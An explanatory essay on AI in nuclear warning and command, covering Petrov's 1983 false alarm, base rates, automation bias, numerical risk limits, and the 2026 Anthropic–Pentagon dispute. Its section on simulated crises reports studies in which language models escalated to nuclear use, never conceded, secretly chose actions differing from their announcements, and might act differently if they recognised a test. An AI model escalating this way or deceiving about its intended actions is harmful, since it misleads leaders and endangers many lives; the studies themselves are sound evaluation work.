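Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where Soviet officers watched American missile fields by satellite. The computer reported one launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rising missiles.

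Petrov knew more about the system than most people who might have been on duty. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the history *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes him as an engineer who worked on the system and only occasionally stood watch. The satellites had gone on combat duty only the year before, according to Pavel Podvig's history of Russian early warning. Petrov knew of their faults and thought they had entered service too soon. But the system was so new that nobody could have given him a false-alarm rate, and the computer rated this alarm's reliability at the highest level.

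He also had evidence from outside the computer. An American first strike would surely have involved hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Colleagues watching the satellite's visual images saw no missiles, though poor light made this weak evidence. Ground radars had detected none either, but missiles in a real attack would not have come into their view for several more minutes.

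Petrov said afterwards that he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. Reporting a false alarm made sense even at those odds, because a mistaken report of a false alarm would be easier to correct than a mistaken report of an attack. If missiles were coming, the radars would show them, and his superiors would have lost some minutes of warning. If he confirmed an attack that was not happening, they might launch before anything corrected him. They might well have waited for the radars anyway. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that retaliation required confirmation from several systems, so a false alarm set off by a cloud may not have led to nuclear war even if Petrov had confirmed it.

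One correct act of distrust does not justify always distrusting the machine. An officer who called every alarm false would have been right every time so far, but would also dismiss the warning of a real attack. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes also rejected their computer's data, which was correct, and shot down an airliner.

How much to trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand, as with tests for a rare disease. Suppose a system raises a false alarm one night in 1,000 and would certainly detect a real attack. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, an alarm is about 100 times more likely to be false than real. In a severe crisis, when the chance is one in 100, the same alarm is about ten times more likely to be real than false. Petrov's example better supports a narrower rule, that the person on watch should have some evidence that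 doesn't come from the machine and know the machine well enough to doubt it for good reasons.

### Why a good record cannot justify the connection

A country could run an AI warning system alongside its existing one for years and count the false alarms. Ten years without one would not rule out a rate as high as one every three years and four months, by the failure-free bound. The trial would also provide no evidence of whether the system would recognise an attack. The country could test it on simulated attacks, but confidence in the system would then depend on how well the simulations were believed to match a real attack.

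The same shortage of data affects training. Paul Scharre has argued that it makes nuclear decisions a poor fit for machine learning. An AI learns from examples, and there are no examples of nuclear attack. Developers would have to simulate attacks, along with whatever false alarms they could think of. The designers of the Soviet satellites anticipated sunlight reflecting off clouds and chose orbits from which a rising missile would appear against black space, but reflected sunlight still caused a false alarm.

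A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than 15 minutes. Officers need part of that time to assess the warning, which may leave a president ten minutes or less to decide. Nobody can repeat an AI's analysis of thousands of sensor readings in that time.

Lin imagines an automatic chain that starts with satellite data and ends in a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader still makes the decision, but has only the information the AI has supplied. A leader in that position may defer to the machine, since laboratory studies found this automation bias in people under much less pressure. Workshop participants added that officers could lose the skill to judge warnings themselves, and might then panic if the AI failed.

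In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States should consider an AI-based system that could order a response its leaders had chosen in advance. The proposal is a rare exception to Lin's claim that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch. Lowther and McGiffin worried that leaders would have too little time to respond, and that an enemy might be tempted to attack if it could kill the president before an order went out. The danger is real, but an automatic response would remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. Missile submarines address the same danger without AI, because they can retaliate after a first strike.

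### Uses with a better case

American commanders want AI for speed and for sorting information. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. If software can sort the data in one minute instead of four, a president has three more minutes to think.

Some workshop participants agreed that more time would help. Others thought that any time AI saved might be lost, because a finished analysis encourages people to decide faster. They also pointed out that a government can gain time in other ways, such as by changing its doctrine. The report recommends comparing AI with those alternatives before installing it.

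Lin discusses how a country's choice of weapons affects how long it can wait before deciding whether to launch. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, so a country that depends on them may feel it has to launch on warning, before it knows whether the warning is true. If it gave them up and relied on submarines, it could wait with little risk, and waiting has great option value when the alarm may be false.

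AI could also help people keep control of the weapons. The US military continuously evaluates everyone who works with nuclear weapons for signs such as debt, drug use and criminal conduct. Lin suggests that AI could flag records for a person to review, or recognise authorised staff by the way they walk. These uses allow time for checking, though a careless reviewer could end someone's career over a record flagged by mistake.

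Lin's main example on warning is a false alarm from November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American computer, which then showed a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains everything a real attack would produce. But that depends on where the AI gets its data. American officers exposed the error by directly contacting the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. An AI connected to each station separately might have detected the contradiction too.

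The safest role for AI in nuclear warning may be to check alarms for signs that they are false. If it could not raise alarms itself, its mistakes could delay a response but not start one. A delay is tolerable for a country whose submarines would survive an attack, but much less so for one that expects to lose its weapons within minutes.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

Language models are most likely to enter this field as advisers, and two studies from 2026 examined how they choose in nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose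 an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

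GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, someone who had tested the model only in games without a deadline would have thought it restrained.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers. They chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

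The two results, 95% and 2%, are closer than they look, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably arose because each side in the games reacted to the other's escalation and played to win. Some of the instructions also encouraged risk by describing one leader as unpredictable and telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

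Neither study can show how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. No people played the same games, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95%, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers either. A model may also act differently if it recognises that it is in a game, and developers have since replaced the models in both studies.

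Simulated play is better at showing that an adviser is unreliable. When Jensen and colleagues asked models the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, the five answers agreed for 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

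### A numerical limit on the risk

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed that governments borrow a method from civil nuclear power by setting a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, such as an accidental launch. They would accept AI only if the whole system stayed below that limit. Governments that only promise to keep a human in the loop have not set such a limit.

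American regulators' benchmarks for nuclear reactors are less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation and less than one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. No one could wait long enough to confirm that a reactor meets them, so engineers list the events that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each pump, valve or operator fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

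The same calculation can be made for false alarms. Suppose a false alarm occurs once in ten years, the watch officer believes one in 100 of them, and the leader orders a launch in one in 100 of the cases that the officer passes on. A mistaken launch would then occur once in 100,000 years on average. Now suppose an AI interprets the sensors and also writes the summary that both people read. If a convincing summary misled each of them half the time, a mistaken launch would occur once in 40 years on average. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how a shared source of error can defeat a safeguard that seems strong.

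Nobody knows the probabilities for the human steps or the AI in real systems, whereas engineers can measure how often a type of valve sticks because thousands are in use. Even reactor estimates deserve some caution. At least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, though many reactors were of older designs or under other regulators. A numerical limit is therefore more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. If the risk exceeds the limit under plausible assumptions, the designers have to separate the safeguards or leave the AI out. A limit would also apply to systems without AI, which have produced several false alarms.

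### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to an August 2026 count by Jensen and colleagues. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea has made no such statement, and neither has Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

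Governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons differ in what they cover. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. France and Britain joined it in a similar statement that year, and Britain also promised to keep human political control however it used AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement doesn't cover the steps leading up to that decision. A month later, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

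Lin considers these statements useful but too vague. They do not specify whether "the loop" includes assessing a warning or recommending targets. The automatic chain that ends in a recommendation would satisfy most of them. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2025 that the United States had no agreed guidance or measures for judging a proposed use of AI in nuclear command.

Other countries also can't check that a government keeps its promise. Satellites can count missile silos, but Lin argues that even an inspector standing beside a computer could not be sure what its software was for. A country can still gain from restraint without a treaty, because a false alarm in its own system endangers it whatever its rivals do.

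### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Most would do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, and armies can test them repeatedly to gather evidence of their reliability. In early 2026 the US defence department had a dispute with Anthropic over these weapons.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

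In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave reliability as the main reason for Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" and the necessary guardrails did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted. Amodei objected to mass surveillance because it was incompatible with democratic values, which would still be true if the AI never made a mistake.

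The department hardly disputed the point about reliability. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account of the meeting that the government did not contest in court. A spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to ASIS's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, traced the quarrel to a planned missile shield called Golden Dome. He also said the military was working out how much autonomy to allow at each level of risk. The case for autonomy is strongest in missile defence, because people may be too slow to respond, but the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were also used for missile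 defence.

Hegseth's main objection was about who should decide how the military uses Anthropic's models. In a public post on 27 February, he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to them for every lawful purpose and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei had already accepted in his statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two still disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a particular use.

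Each side had a reasonable point. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call during a missile attack. A lawful use can still be beyond what the AI can do, though, and the developer may know this before the customer does. But Anthropic's public statement gave no failure rates, so outsiders could not tell how far the models fell short or what result would change the company's mind.

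The department could have ended the contract and chosen another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. Instead Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. In a March memo, Michael justified this by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected that reasoning. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access a model running on the department's systems and that its usage limits were purely contractual. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the only objection specific to Anthropic. In Lee and See's terms, the department doubted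 the company's purpose, whereas Anthropic's own doubts were about how its product would perform. The court ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. The third thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case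 as ongoing in November. The courts ruled on procurement law and free speech, so neither had to decide whether the models were reliable enough to choose targets.
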